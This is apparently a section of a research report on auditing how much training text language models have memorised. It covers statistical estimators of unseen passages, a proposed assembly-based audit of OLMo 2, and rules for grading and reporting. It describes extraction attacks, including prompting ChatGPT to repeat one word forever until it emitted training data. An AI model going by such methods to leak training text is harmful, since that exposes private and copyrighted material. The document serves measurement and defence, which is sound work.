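*De novo transcriptome assembly* found that SPAdes performed well on RNA in its single-cell mode, possibly because that mode allows for uneven depth. In its single-cell and RNA modes, between 88.0% and 97.5% of the reads, depending on the dataset, could be matched back to the assembled sequences. Matching reads back is a reasonable check for RNA, because nearly all of the reads come from real molecules. It would be misleading for a language model, because a contig built entirely from invented text would also match the outputs it came from.

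## How much memorised text remains unseen after sampling?

An assembler can't recover a passage that none of the model's outputs contains. An auditor with 10,000 outputs would therefore want to know how much memorised text another 10,000 would add, and how much would still be missing after that. This is easy to calculate for one passage of known probability, but much harder for an unknown number of passages.

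### One passage at a time

As noted earlier, a passage with probability p of appearing in one output has a 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ chance of appearing at least once in n outputs. Rearranging this formula gives the number of outputs needed for any level of certainty:

outputs needed = log(1 − required certainty) ÷ log(1 − extraction probability)

| Extraction probability | Outputs for a 50% chance | Outputs for a 95% chance |
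|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 29 |
| 1% | 69 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 2,995 |
| 0.001% | about 69,000 | about 300,000 |

If a passage has a small probability p of appearing in each output, it takes about 3 ÷ p outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Conversely, if a passage doesn't appear in 3,000 outputs from one prompt, its probability after that prompt is probably below 0.1%, though the model may still have memorised it.

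Hayes and colleagues built their measure, (n, p)-discoverable extraction, on this formula. A passage counts as extractable if the model, given the text before it, would produce it at least once in n outputs with probability p or more. Auditors can choose n and p to suit the potential harm. A thief can test credit card numbers elsewhere, so even a small chance that a real one appears at least once in many outputs may be too high.

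Pythia 2.8B's training data includes internal emails from Enron, an energy company. In a test on 10,000 of these emails, greedy decoding reproduced 1.3% of the targets. Sampling needed more than 17 outputs per email to match that rate at a 50% chance of success, and more than 169 at 99.9%. With unlimited outputs, the rate would rise to 9.04%. The other emails presumably contain at least one token outside the model's 40 most probable, so sampling would never produce them.

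A model sampled many times could also match an email by chance, so the team ran the same test on emails from a spam collection that the model had not seen. The share of emails with at least a 90% chance of being reproduced within 500,000 outputs was 0.3% for this collection and 4.4% for the Enron emails.

### Many passages with unknown probabilities

This calculation requires the text of the passage. An auditor who doesn't know which passages the model has memorised has the same problem as a zoologist who wants to know how many species live on an island after seeing only some of them. The species seen only once or twice are the most informative, because the zoologist has probably missed others that are equally rare.

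The best-known method dates from the Second World War. According to *Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025), Alan Turing developed it while working to break the Enigma code, and I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next passage is new = passages seen exactly once ÷ passages drawn

The share of outputs whose passage appears exactly once in the sample is an estimate of the missing mass, the combined probability of all passages not yet seen. To see why, suppose one output is removed from the sample and treated as the next to arrive. Its passage would be new only if no other output contained it, so it must have appeared exactly once in the full sample.

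A different formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen passages:

unseen passages ≥ (passages seen once)² ÷ (2 × passages seen twice)

Suppose an auditor has 10,000 matched outputs, each containing one recognised passage:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Passages seen once | | 2,000 |
| Passages seen twice | | 500 |
| Chance that the next matched output contains a new passage | 2,000 ÷ 10,000 | 20% |
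| Minimum number of unseen passages | 2,000² ÷ (2 × 500) | 4,000 |

The Chao1 figure would be about right if the rare passages were all equally likely to appear. If each appeared 0.5 times on average in 10,000 outputs, the number of passages seen twice would be a quarter of the number seen once, as in the table, and the number never seen would be double the number seen once. That gives 4,000 unseen passages, each with a probability of 0.005% per output. Unequal probabilities can only raise the unseen total, because very rare passages add to it without adding much to the counts of passages seen once or twice.

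The 20% and the 4,000 are therefore separate findings, because the same 20% could be spread across 4,000 unseen passages or 400,000 much rarer ones. The 20% also applies only to matched outputs, so if one output in 100 contains a recognised passage, only about one in 500 will contain a new one.

The two estimates can differ greatly in accuracy. *Rarity of Singletons Matters* (Vipulanandan, Premaratne and Sarkar, 2026) gives an example in which a language model answered the same question 15 times. The answers had six different meanings, of which three appeared once and two appeared twice. Good–Turing gives a missing mass of 3 ÷ 15, or 20%, close to the 21% assumed in the example. But the example divides that 21% among 21 unseen meanings, and Chao1 gives a minimum of only 2.25 unseen meanings.

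The main concern with these estimates is that they are fragile when samples are small. If a sixteenth answer had repeated one of the three meanings seen once, the estimated missing mass would have fallen to 12.5% and the Chao1 estimate to 0.67. Good–Turing is much steadier with larger samples. *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion* (2025) attributes to Herbert Robbins a bound that implies a typical Good–Turing error of at most about one percentage point with 10,000 independent draws.

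### Forecasting what more outputs would add

An auditor deciding whether to buy more queries may not need a total. The Good–Toulmin formula forecasts how many new passages a further batch would reveal:

new passages = t × f₁ − t² × f₂ + t³ × f₃ − …

Here f₁ is the number of passages seen once, f₂ the number seen twice, and so on. The size of the new batch relative to the old one is t. Suppose that in the example above, 83 passages appeared three times, 10 four times and one five times. Leaving aside the few very common passages, the forecast for another 10,000 matched outputs is 2,000 − 500 + 83 − 10 + 1 = 1,574.

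The formula works well until the sample doubles but can become unstable beyond that. For another 40,000 outputs, t is 4, and the formula multiplies the number of passages seen five times by 4⁵, or 1,024, so one more such passage would add 1,024 to the forecast.

Geneticists have the same problem when they predict whether sequencing the same prepared DNA again will find new fragments or mostly repeat old ones. The program preseq makes longer forecasts by replacing the series with a ratio of polynomials, which is more stable. Smoothed Good–Turing instead reduces the weight of the later terms.

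### How well extrapolation has worked

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tried to estimate how much training text a model would output if someone could query it forever. They prompted nine open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, generated a billion tokens from each, and counted the distinct 50-token sequences that also occurred in the training data.

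They rejected mark-recapture, which estimates a fish population by marking some fish, releasing them and counting how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. This method assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model produces some sequences far more readily than others. Instead, their program used the Good–Turing estimator to calculate the chance that the next memorised sequence would be new, simulated a draw with that chance, updated the counts and repeated the process.

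For GPT-Neo 6B, they could compare the prediction with a much larger sample:

| GPT-Neo 6B | Different 50-token sequences |
|---|---|
| Found in 1 billion tokens | 591,475 |
| Predicted by Chao1 | 2,290,163 |
| Predicted by repeated Good–Turing | 3,564,957 |
| Found after generating 500 times as much text | over 30 million |

Good–Turing was the better of the two, but it predicted less than an eighth as many sequences as the model eventually produced. It also ranked two models in the wrong order. From the first billion tokens, it estimated that Pythia 1.4B would emit more memorised text than GPT-Neo 6B (4.4 million sequences against 3.6 million), but GPT-Neo overtook it in much larger samples. The estimate for GPT-Neo stabilised only after the team had extracted about 500 million examples.

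The team had far less data from ChatGPT, which then used GPT-3.5 Turbo. They asked it to repeat a single word forever, but it eventually broke off and wrote other text, some of it copied from training data. For $200, they extracted over 10,000 different examples, more than 93% of which appeared only once. Good–Turing gave a minimum of 1.5 million sequences, but Nasr and colleagues advise against using that figure because the sample was too small. They calculate that if ChatGPT followed the same curve as GPT-Neo 6B, the total would be in the hundreds of millions, or about a gigabyte of text. That estimate is also unreliable because it depends on a comparison with only one other model.

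Later work has applied these methods to facts that are easier to count. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, prompted nine models for lists of theorems and diseases, removed names they couldn't verify, and used smoothed Good–Turing to estimate how many more each model could list. ChatGPT-4o listed fewer theorems than ChatGPT-3.5 (702 compared with 868), but its estimated total was higher (1,189 compared with 1,064).

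To check the method, Li and colleagues hid between half and three-quarters of the answers and predicted how many new theorems the hidden answers contained. The predictions were close, but they covered at most three times as much additional data as the method had seen, while the published totals assume 100 times as much. The experience with GPT-Neo suggests that accuracy over the shorter range is weak evidence of accuracy over the longer one.

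### Estimating coverage from overlaps

The methods so far require the auditor to decide which outputs contain the same passage. Geneticists who study microbial communities can avoid the equivalent step with Nonpareil, a program that estimates coverage from how often sequencing reads overlap, without a reference genome or a list of species.

*Recovering complete and draft population genomes from metagenome datasets* describes how Nonpareil estimates coverage. The program takes a subset of the reads, compares their ends with the rest, and calculates redundancy, the share that overlap at least one other read. From the number of matches per read, it then works out how redundancy would rise with sample size and converts that curve into a coverage estimate. If most reads already overlap others, little of the community's DNA is left to find.

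The curve also shows how much more sequencing a project needs. In *Terabase-Scale Coassembly of a Tropical Soil Microbiome*, Nonpareil projected that 1.25 trillion letters of DNA would cover 95% of the diversity in the soil. The researchers had 3.4 trillion but were cautious about concluding that this was enough.

An auditor could calculate the same redundancy from model outputs, but invented text would distort it. Suppose 400 of 1,000 outputs cover a memorised book completely and the other 600 are unrelated inventions. At most 40% of the outputs would overlap, so much of the source would seem to be missing. Stock phrases would have the opposite effect, because they create overlaps between outputs with no common source. The auditor would have to remove both kinds of text first, which is difficult without a copy of the book.

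*Differences in metagenome coverage may confound abundance-based and diversity conclusions* points out that Nonpareil's estimate leaves out DNA that never entered the sequencing library. An auditor who used the same method to estimate how much memorised text remains unseen would therefore miss passages that none of the prompts elicit.

### When the counts mislead

Good–Turing assumes independent draws, so collecting many outputs from each prompt can make its estimate badly wrong. Suppose an auditor collects 100 outputs from each of 300 prompts, and each prompt produces its own passage in most of its outputs. No passage appears exactly once, so the estimated missing mass is zero. This is reasonable for another output from the same 300 prompts, but a new prompt would almost certainly reveal a new passage. The auditor should instead count how many prompts produced each passage. Each of the 300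 passages is then seen once in 300 draws, and the estimated missing mass is 100%.

This correction doesn't help if each prompt comes from the previous output. *Just Wing It* (2024) studies Good–Turing estimation for sequences in which each item depends on the one before, and reports that this case has received much less attention than independent draws.

Overlapping outputs cause a different problem. Suppose that one output contains tokens 1–200 of a memorised passage and another contains tokens 101–300. The result depends on what the auditor counts:

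| Unit | Seen once | Seen twice | Estimated missing mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact text of each output | 2 | 0 | 2 ÷ 2 = 100% |
| 50-token sequences | 200 | 51 | 200 ÷ 302 = 66% |
| Whole passage, after joining the overlap | 0 | 1 | 0 ÷ 2 = 0% |

Two outputs are far too few for an estimate, but the same thing happens in large samples. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) groups sampled items by the words they share, and notes that leaving paraphrases in separate groups inflates the number of items seen only once. The 30 million sequences from GPT-Neo 6B are not 30 million separate passages either, since a single 300-token passage contains 251 overlapping 50-token sequences.

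An auditor who has a reference text can avoid this by dividing it into fixed sections in advance. Without one, the auditor has to use overlaps to decide which outputs belong together, as an assembler does. Any mistake in joining them also affects the estimate of what is missing.

An auditor's estimate also counts only text the auditor can recognise as memorised. For ChatGPT, whose training data is secret, the 2023 study compared outputs with nine terabytes of public text. In a sample of 494 outputs, this comparison identified 70 as memorised, while manual web searches identified 150.

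### A different prompt gives a different total

The most serious limitation is that each estimate applies only to the mix of prompts that produced the sample, because changing the prompts changes the probability of every passage.

In the attack on ChatGPT, asking the model to repeat "company" produced training text over 164 times as often as asking it to repeat "know". Li and colleagues found that clearer instructions, requests for 20 theorems at a time instead of 10, and a sampling rule that allowed less likely words all raised both the number of theorems they saw and the estimated total. Because the estimate changes with the prompt and sampling rule, it is not a true total of the model's knowledge.

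Different prompts also elicit different passages. The 2023 study examined 5,010 training sequences that GPT-Neo 6B was already known to reproduce when prompted with the text before them. Random snippets of Wikipedia elicited only 1,799 of these (36%), even after the model had generated several hundred billion tokens. They also elicited 618 sequences that prompting with the preceding text had missed.

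Direct prompts worked much less well on ChatGPT. The researchers took the 1,000 longest passages that the repeated-word attack had extracted and gave the model all but the last 50 tokens of each. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model without the chat format, completed 75%. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025) later used two new attacks to recover thousands of training examples from commercial models. Extrapolating from ordinary conversations would have missed any text that only such attacks can extract.

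An auditor should therefore report the prompts and sampling rule with any estimate of unseen text, and describe the estimate as the amount of memorised text that more queries of the same kind would reveal. The auditor could test how far the estimate applies beyond the original mix of prompts by holding back some types of prompt and checking whether they produce many new passages.

### Memorised text that sampling won't reach

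An auditor with the model's weights and a copy of the book can calculate the exact probability of every passage, including those far too unlikely to appear in a sample, and so doesn't have to extrapolate. Cooper and colleagues did this for four books with Llama 3.1 70B in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*.

They paired each book with a control, a newer book by the same author. For *The Da Vinci Code*, the control was Dan Brown's *The Secret of Secrets*, published in 2025. After removing quotations from older texts, they took the highest probability of any passage in the control and rounded it up to the next power of ten. This gave a memorisation threshold of 10⁻²¹, or one in a billion trillion.

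Such a low probability can still be evidence of memorisation, because no passage of Brown's own unmemorised prose in the newer book had a higher one. But to have a 95% chance of seeing a passage at the threshold, an auditor would need about 3 × 10²¹ outputs, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe to generate at 1,000 a second.

The team therefore calls a passage extractable only if it passes the threshold and also has a 95% chance of appearing within a realistic query budget. For a budget of 100,000 queries, this requires a probability of at least 0.003%:

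| Share of *The Da Vinci Code* | Word for word | Within five token edits |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the memorisation threshold | 68.5% | 51.5% |
| Reachable within 100,000 queries | 12.3% | 18.7% |

Counting near-verbatim versions as matches raises the share of text that sampling can reach. It also lowers the share counted as memorised, but only because the search for these versions misses some very unlikely text.

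The 68.5% includes passages that barely pass the threshold, but the share is still 55.6% with a threshold 100,000 times higher. At the original threshold, the share was 53.3% for *The Hunger Games* and 31.3% for Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. The model had memorised almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*, a thriller by Joseph Finder.

Collecting even the 12.3% would take a lot of queries, because the budget is 100,000 queries for each passage. A book as short as *The Great Gatsby* has about 1,350 separate 50-token passages, so the full budget for the book would be about 135 million queries.

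Constrained beam search, which takes far less compute than sampling, recovered 10.4% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word, including 1.8% of the book that sampling would probably not have produced within 100,000 attempts. Longer prompts might also make more of the book recoverable, as they did for *Beloved*.

The gap between 68.5% and 12.3% means that a low missing mass can be very misleading in an audit by sampling. More than half of the book is memorised but so unlikely to appear that it adds almost nothing to the chance of seeing a new passage. With these prompts, an auditor could sample until new passages had almost stopped appearing, join every output correctly, and still have less than a fifth of the memorised text.

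## How could an assembly-based audit be run and checked?

The easiest way to test assembly is on a model whose training data anyone can search, because an auditor could look up every contig and see whether each join exists in a real document. No one appears to have run such an audit, so the design below is a proposal. Researchers have tested most of its parts separately, in extraction studies or in genetics, but the numbers of documents, prompts and outputs are only suggestions.

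### A model with searchable training data

Ai2, a non-profit research institute, publishes the weights, training data and code of its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Jiacheng Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of this data for text that also appears in a model's output. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, the data contains 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The search takes about 4.5 seconds for an average output of 458 tokens.

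The tool is fast because its search engine, infini-gram, keeps a suffix array of the training data, the same kind of sorted list that an assembler can use to find overlaps. To find the longest match that starts at a given word of the output, the program looks up where the output from that word onward would fall in the list. The entry with the longest match must be immediately before or after that position, so one lookup is enough.

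OLMoTrace's own results are less suitable for grading contigs because its matches stop at full stops and line breaks, so a contig of ten sentences would be split into at least ten pieces. It also keeps only about one match per 20 output tokens, favouring long and unusual ones. An auditor should query infini-gram directly, because its public service can count how often a whole string occurs and retrieve the documents that contain it.

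OLMo 2 32B is probably the best model for a first full audit. infini-gram's *API Endpoint* lists an index of its complete training data, but none for Olmo 3, which Ai2 announced in November 2025 in *Olmo 3*. Simon Willison's weblog quotes Ai2 as saying that Olmo 3 works with OLMoTrace, but an auditor would still need to query an index directly. For a cheaper pilot, the auditor could use the Pythia models, which were trained on the Pile, because infini-gram also lists an index of that dataset. Another option is the five small open models in Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), which have 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters. Models this small may have memorised too little text to assemble, and the auditor would first need to find or build an index of their training data.

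### Fixing the plan before the first query

In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues divide an extraction procedure into five choices: the model, the sampling rule, the prompts, the score, and the rule for turning a score into a claim. Their limit on false positives holds only if researchers fix all five before they see any scores. An auditor who kept adding prompts until a long contig appeared would lose that protection. A first audit could use these amounts:

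| Part of the plan | Amount |
|---|---|
| Training documents | 200 |
| Control documents | 200 |
| Prompts per document | 20 |
| Outputs per prompt | 25 |
| Tokens per output | 300 |
| Total | 200,000 outputs, or 60 million tokens |

Cooper estimates that Xinyue Liu and colleagues' study of 81 books used 810 million output tokens for GPT-4o alone, more than ten times as many.

The auditor can use the public weights to calculate extraction probabilities, then draw training documents from groups with low, medium and high memorisation. In a purely random sample, most documents would give the assembler nothing to join, because OLMo 2 32B reproduced fewer than 1% of the 50-token Wikipedia targets exactly. Results from the grouped sample would describe those groups and not the training data as a whole.

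The controls should be similar documents written after the model's training cutoff, and the auditor can use the training index to check them for older text. If the developer keeps the training data secret, the auditor can search web crawls through infini-gram mini's *API Endpoint* to see at least whether a text was already online.

To test what someone without the document could rebuild, the auditor should use prompts that contain only what that person might know, such as the title, the subject and the opening sentence. The auditor can also try prompts that quote later passages, but should report those results separately.

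For each read, the auditor records the model version, the sampling rule, the prompt, the output number, and where in that output the read starts and ends. Anyone with these records can trace a join back to the outputs that support it and see whether they all came from one prompt.

The program then removes phrases that the prompt supplied. It should split the output at each removed phrase and treat the two parts as separate reads, because joining them would create a sequence that the model never wrote. Some prompt leakage will remain, so the control prompts need to be equally detailed.

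### Assembling the reads

The auditor should first practise on artificial reads cut from the chosen documents at known positions. *Unicycler*, a paper on an assembler for bacterial genomes, reports a similar test with simulated reads. Because those reads came from the reference genome, every misassembly had to be the assembler's mistake. With real reads, an apparent misassembly could also reflect a difference between the reference and the bacteria in the laboratory.

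In an audit, the model itself could also have produced the wrong join. If the assembler handles the artificial reads well but makes many errors with the model's outputs, the outputs are the more likely cause. If the assembler fails on the artificial reads, the auditor can improve it before paying for queries.

For the real run, the auditor keeps the reads that contain enough matching evidence on their own and uses half of the controls to set the minimum overlap. An overlap assembler then joins the reads and ends a contig wherever two continuations are possible, saving both for later inspection. The auditor runs the same program with the same settings on the other half of the controls to measure how often it builds contigs from text the model can't have memorised. The first half can't be used for this because the minimum overlap was set using that half.

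### Looking up each contig

The auditor first uses infini-gram to count how often the whole contig occurs in the training data. If the count is at least one, some document contains the contig verbatim. The query should use the original capitals and punctuation, because infini-gram matches exact tokens. It should also start and end with a complete word.

If the answer is zero, the program looks for the longest opening of the contig that does occur. It can do this by trying half the contig, then a longer or shorter opening depending on the answer, which takes about nine queries for a 300-word contig. It then repeats the search from the next word. With *A Tale of Two Cities* as the reference, the false contig from the earlier example would split here:

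```
it was the best of times it was the | age of wisdom
```

Both pieces are in the book, but the second starts six words too late. The assembler has skipped "worst of times it was the".

Common phrases can occur in thousands of documents, so finding two joined pieces in different documents doesn't prove that the join is wrong. The auditor has to check whether any document contains them side by side. The search tool infini-gram can look for two strings up to 1,000 tokens apart, but it checks only a sample of the matches for a string with more than 50,000, so it may report zero when a document does contain both. Longer pieces make this error less likely.

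A contig can also fail the exact search because of one changed word. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables and functions. For excerpts longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was about 30 to 45 percentage points worse than another method at ranking the true source near the top. Each new name broke the match into short pieces that many documents shared.

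The auditor therefore needs a second search that tolerates small differences. In *InfiniSearch*, Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers (2026) combine a suffix array with additional keywords to find inexact matches, and they tried this on a collection of 4.6 trillion tokens. Such a search could find possible sources, which the auditor would then compare with the contig word by word.

Finally, the auditor checks the outputs behind each wrong join. The error came from the model if a single output already contains the join, and from the assembler if the join appears only after two outputs are combined.

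### Grading the assembly

Geneticists have long had to grade assemblies in which longer contigs may simply contain more mistakes. *QUAST* (Gurevich, Saveliev and colleagues, 2013) introduced a program for doing this. Its online version, described in *WebQUAST*, groups its measures into contiguity, correctness, completeness and contamination. For an audit, these correspond to how long the contigs are, how accurate their joins are, how much of the source they cover, and how much of their text comes from somewhere else.

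The usual measure of length is N50. *GAGE-B*, an evaluation of assemblers for bacterial genomes, explains it with a genome of 5 million letters. The program adds up the contigs from longest to shortest until the total passes 2.5 million, and the length of the last one added is the N50. An assembler can raise its N50 by joining contigs wrongly, so geneticists also calculate a corrected value after breaking contigs at the errors. *SWAP-Assembler* includes these results for the bacterium *R. sphaeroides*:

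| Assembler | N50, in thousands of letters | Errors | N50 after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOAPdenovo | 131.7 | 414 | 14.3 |
| SWAP-Assembler | 16.2 | 7 | 12.3 |
| Velvet | 15.7 | 35 | 14.5 |

SOAPdenovo's N50 was more than eight times Velvet's before correction but slightly lower than Velvet's afterwards. An auditor who reported only contig length could be misled in the same way.

N50 is less useful when most of the source is missing, because the contigs may not add up to half its length. The median contig length is simpler, provided that the auditor first breaks the contigs at errors and sets a minimum contig length in advance. Without a fixed minimum, an assembler could raise the median by discarding short contigs.

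*GAGE-B* calls a wrong join within one chromosome a relocation if the two pieces belong at least 1,000 letters apart or overlap by at least that much. It calls a join between different chromosomes a translocation. An audit could likewise distinguish joins within one document from joins between two. The 1,000-letter limit, about 190 English words, is too generous for text because an audit using it would overlook a missing paragraph. An auditor might instead count any jump of more than ten words as a misassembly and treat smaller ones as edits.

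Suppose that an assembler builds 40 contigs with 20,000 words in total from documents that contain 100,000 words. The search finds 32 contigs whole and five wrong joins among the others. After the auditor breaks the contigs at those joins, the median length is 340 words, while the longest matching run in any single output is 400 words. Together, the contigs cover 18,000 different words of the documents:

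| Score | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contigs found whole in one document | 32 ÷ 40 | 80% |
| Misassemblies per 10,000 words | 5 ÷ 20,000 × 10,000 | 2.5 |
| Coverage of the known documents | 18,000 ÷ 100,000 | 18% |
| Median contig length ÷ longest run in one output | 340 ÷ 400 | 0.85 |

An audit needs to report the error rate alongside contig length, because an assembler that joined nothing would have no misassemblies. *GAGE*, an earlier evaluation, plots N50 against the average distance between errors for this reason. In the example, errors are 4,000 words apart on average. If they occurred at random at that rate, a 340-word contig would have about an 8% chance of containing one, and a 5,000-word contig about a 71% chance.

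The last score is demanding because it compares a typical contig with the best single output. A value above 1 would mean that more than half of the contigs were longer than anything the model reproduced in a single output. A value below 1 doesn't rule out a few very long contigs, so the auditor should also report the longest correct one.

Repeats make coverage harder to measure. *HGGA*, which describes another assembler, explains that QUAST lets a contig from a repeated region count at several places in the genome. Cooper objected to the same practice in the study by Xinyue Liu and colleagues. An auditor could avoid this by counting each contig once, at its best position.

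The auditor should also report how much of the text appears more than once, because coverage doesn't measure repetition. Ahmed and colleagues got 97.5% of *The Great Gatsby* from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the output also repeated long parts of the novel.

### Comparisons that would justify the extra work

Assembly can't raise coverage, because every word in a contig already appears in some output. It can only show how the pieces connect. The first step is therefore to compare the contigs with the longest matching runs in single outputs. If the contigs aren't longer than those runs, assembly has added only a risk of error.

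The second comparison is with step-by-step continuation, using the same budget. The proposed plan allows 500 outputs of 300 tokens for each document. That is 150,000 tokens, enough to write out a 2,000-word document more than 50 times, so the auditor could restart a failed continuation run many times. To outperform continuation, assembly would have to recover longer correct passages or passages that continuation never reaches.

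The auditor should match both the number of requests and the number of tokens, including those in the prompts. Continuation sends earlier text back to the model at every step, which can use more tokens than the new text. Repeated sampling can also use many prompt tokens. In Cooper's estimate for GPT-4o, prompts account for about 600 million of the 1.4 billion tokens, mostly because the program sent each plot summary 100 times.

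The unused half of the controls provides the third comparison. Suppose these 100 documents produce 5 contigs of at least 200 words, while 100 equally long training documents produce 20. About a quarter of the contigs from the training documents could then be false positives.

It would also be useful to arrange the same outputs using the documents as a guide, which gives the best order possible for those outputs. If this produces 2,000-word passages but the assembler produces only 300-word ones, the fragments exist and the difficulty is in joining them. If both methods stop at 300 words, a better assembler wouldn't help.

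### What an auditor could claim

Suppose 60 outputs from 15 prompts combine into a correct 3,000-word contig. The auditor can say that these queries together yield the passage, and that a person without the document could assemble it using the stated method. It would be wrong to say that the model gives users 3,000 words of the document, because no single output contains that much. The longest single output is a better guide to what one person might see after one request.

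A matching document isn't necessarily the one the model learned from. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace's results don't show what caused an output.

US courts have already considered how much text small fragments can add up to. In *Authors Guild v. Google* (2015), a federal appeals court examined Google's scanning of millions of books for a search engine that displayed short excerpts (snippets). Ahmed and colleagues mention the case as an example of exact copying that served a new function.

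Google divided each page into eight snippets and showed at most three per search of a book. It permanently blocked one snippet on each page and one whole page in every ten. These blocks alone would have left about 79% of a book visible to someone who ran enough searches, but a large effort recovered no more than 16% of a book, in scattered pieces. The court decided that this was not an effective substitute for the book and ruled in Google's favour.

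The court considered the fragments' total length, their disorder and the effort involved, so an audit should report all three. But an auditor can't treat the 16% as a legal limit on coverage. Google's snippets had fixed edges and did not overlap, so a searcher could not join them by matching their ends. Model outputs can overlap, and an assembly would test whether that makes the fragments easier to put together. Unlike snippets from scanned pages, model outputs can also contain invented text.

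Cooper treats substitution as a separate question from memorisation and extraction. Even a correct contig might be too short, too expensive or too full of gaps to replace a purchased book. Cooper notes that the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a US case about training language models, said that evidence of harm to a book's market could count against fair use, but that the plaintiffs had not shown it. An assembly score could inform that argument, but it wouldn't measure lost sales.

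### Reporting costs and handling the text

Cooper argues that cost is part of any claim about extraction from a commercial service, because it determines who could realistically carry out the extraction. An auditor could report the price per 1,000 correctly recovered words. Ahmed and colleagues' continuation requests for *Harry Potter* cost about $1.60 per 1,000 words with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 4 cents with Gemini 2.5 Pro, if the book has the roughly 77,000 words that Cooper gives. Cost doesn't reliably predict the result, though. With Claude, the run on *The Hobbit* cost $134.87 and its longest block had 8,835 words, while the run on *A Game of Thrones* cost $124.49 and its longest block had 1,091 words.

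For an open model run on the auditor's own computers, the report should give the number of tokens and processor hours so others can work out the price. It should include failed runs and the time spent correcting joins by hand. Cooper also considers disclosure of funding and conflicts of interest a minimum requirement, since many researchers in this field now work on copyright lawsuits.

Reconstructed text needs more care than the separate outputs because joining two outputs into a contig could identify someone whom neither output identified. For example, one output might contain a person's name and workplace, and another the same workplace and a home address. A first audit should therefore use public-domain documents. If private details appear anyway, the auditor should restrict access to both the outputs and the contigs, remove the details from any published examples, and delete the text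 once the checks are complete.

Sending a contig to infini-gram's public service can also expose private text to an outside server and may reveal that a model has memorised it. For sensitive material, the auditor should search an index on a private computer. Jiacheng Liu and colleagues have published the core of their software, but they store their indexes on 40 terabytes of solid-state disks, so indexing a smaller collection would be more practical.

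An auditor could handle copyrighted text as Ahmed and colleagues did. They published only short excerpts from books still in copyright, and released complete comparisons for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, which are in the public domain. They notified the four companies on 9 September 2025 and waited 90 days before publishing. An auditor could also publish each contig's length, errors and position in the source instead of its text. Other researchers with lawful copies could then check the scores without the auditor distributing a reconstructed book.
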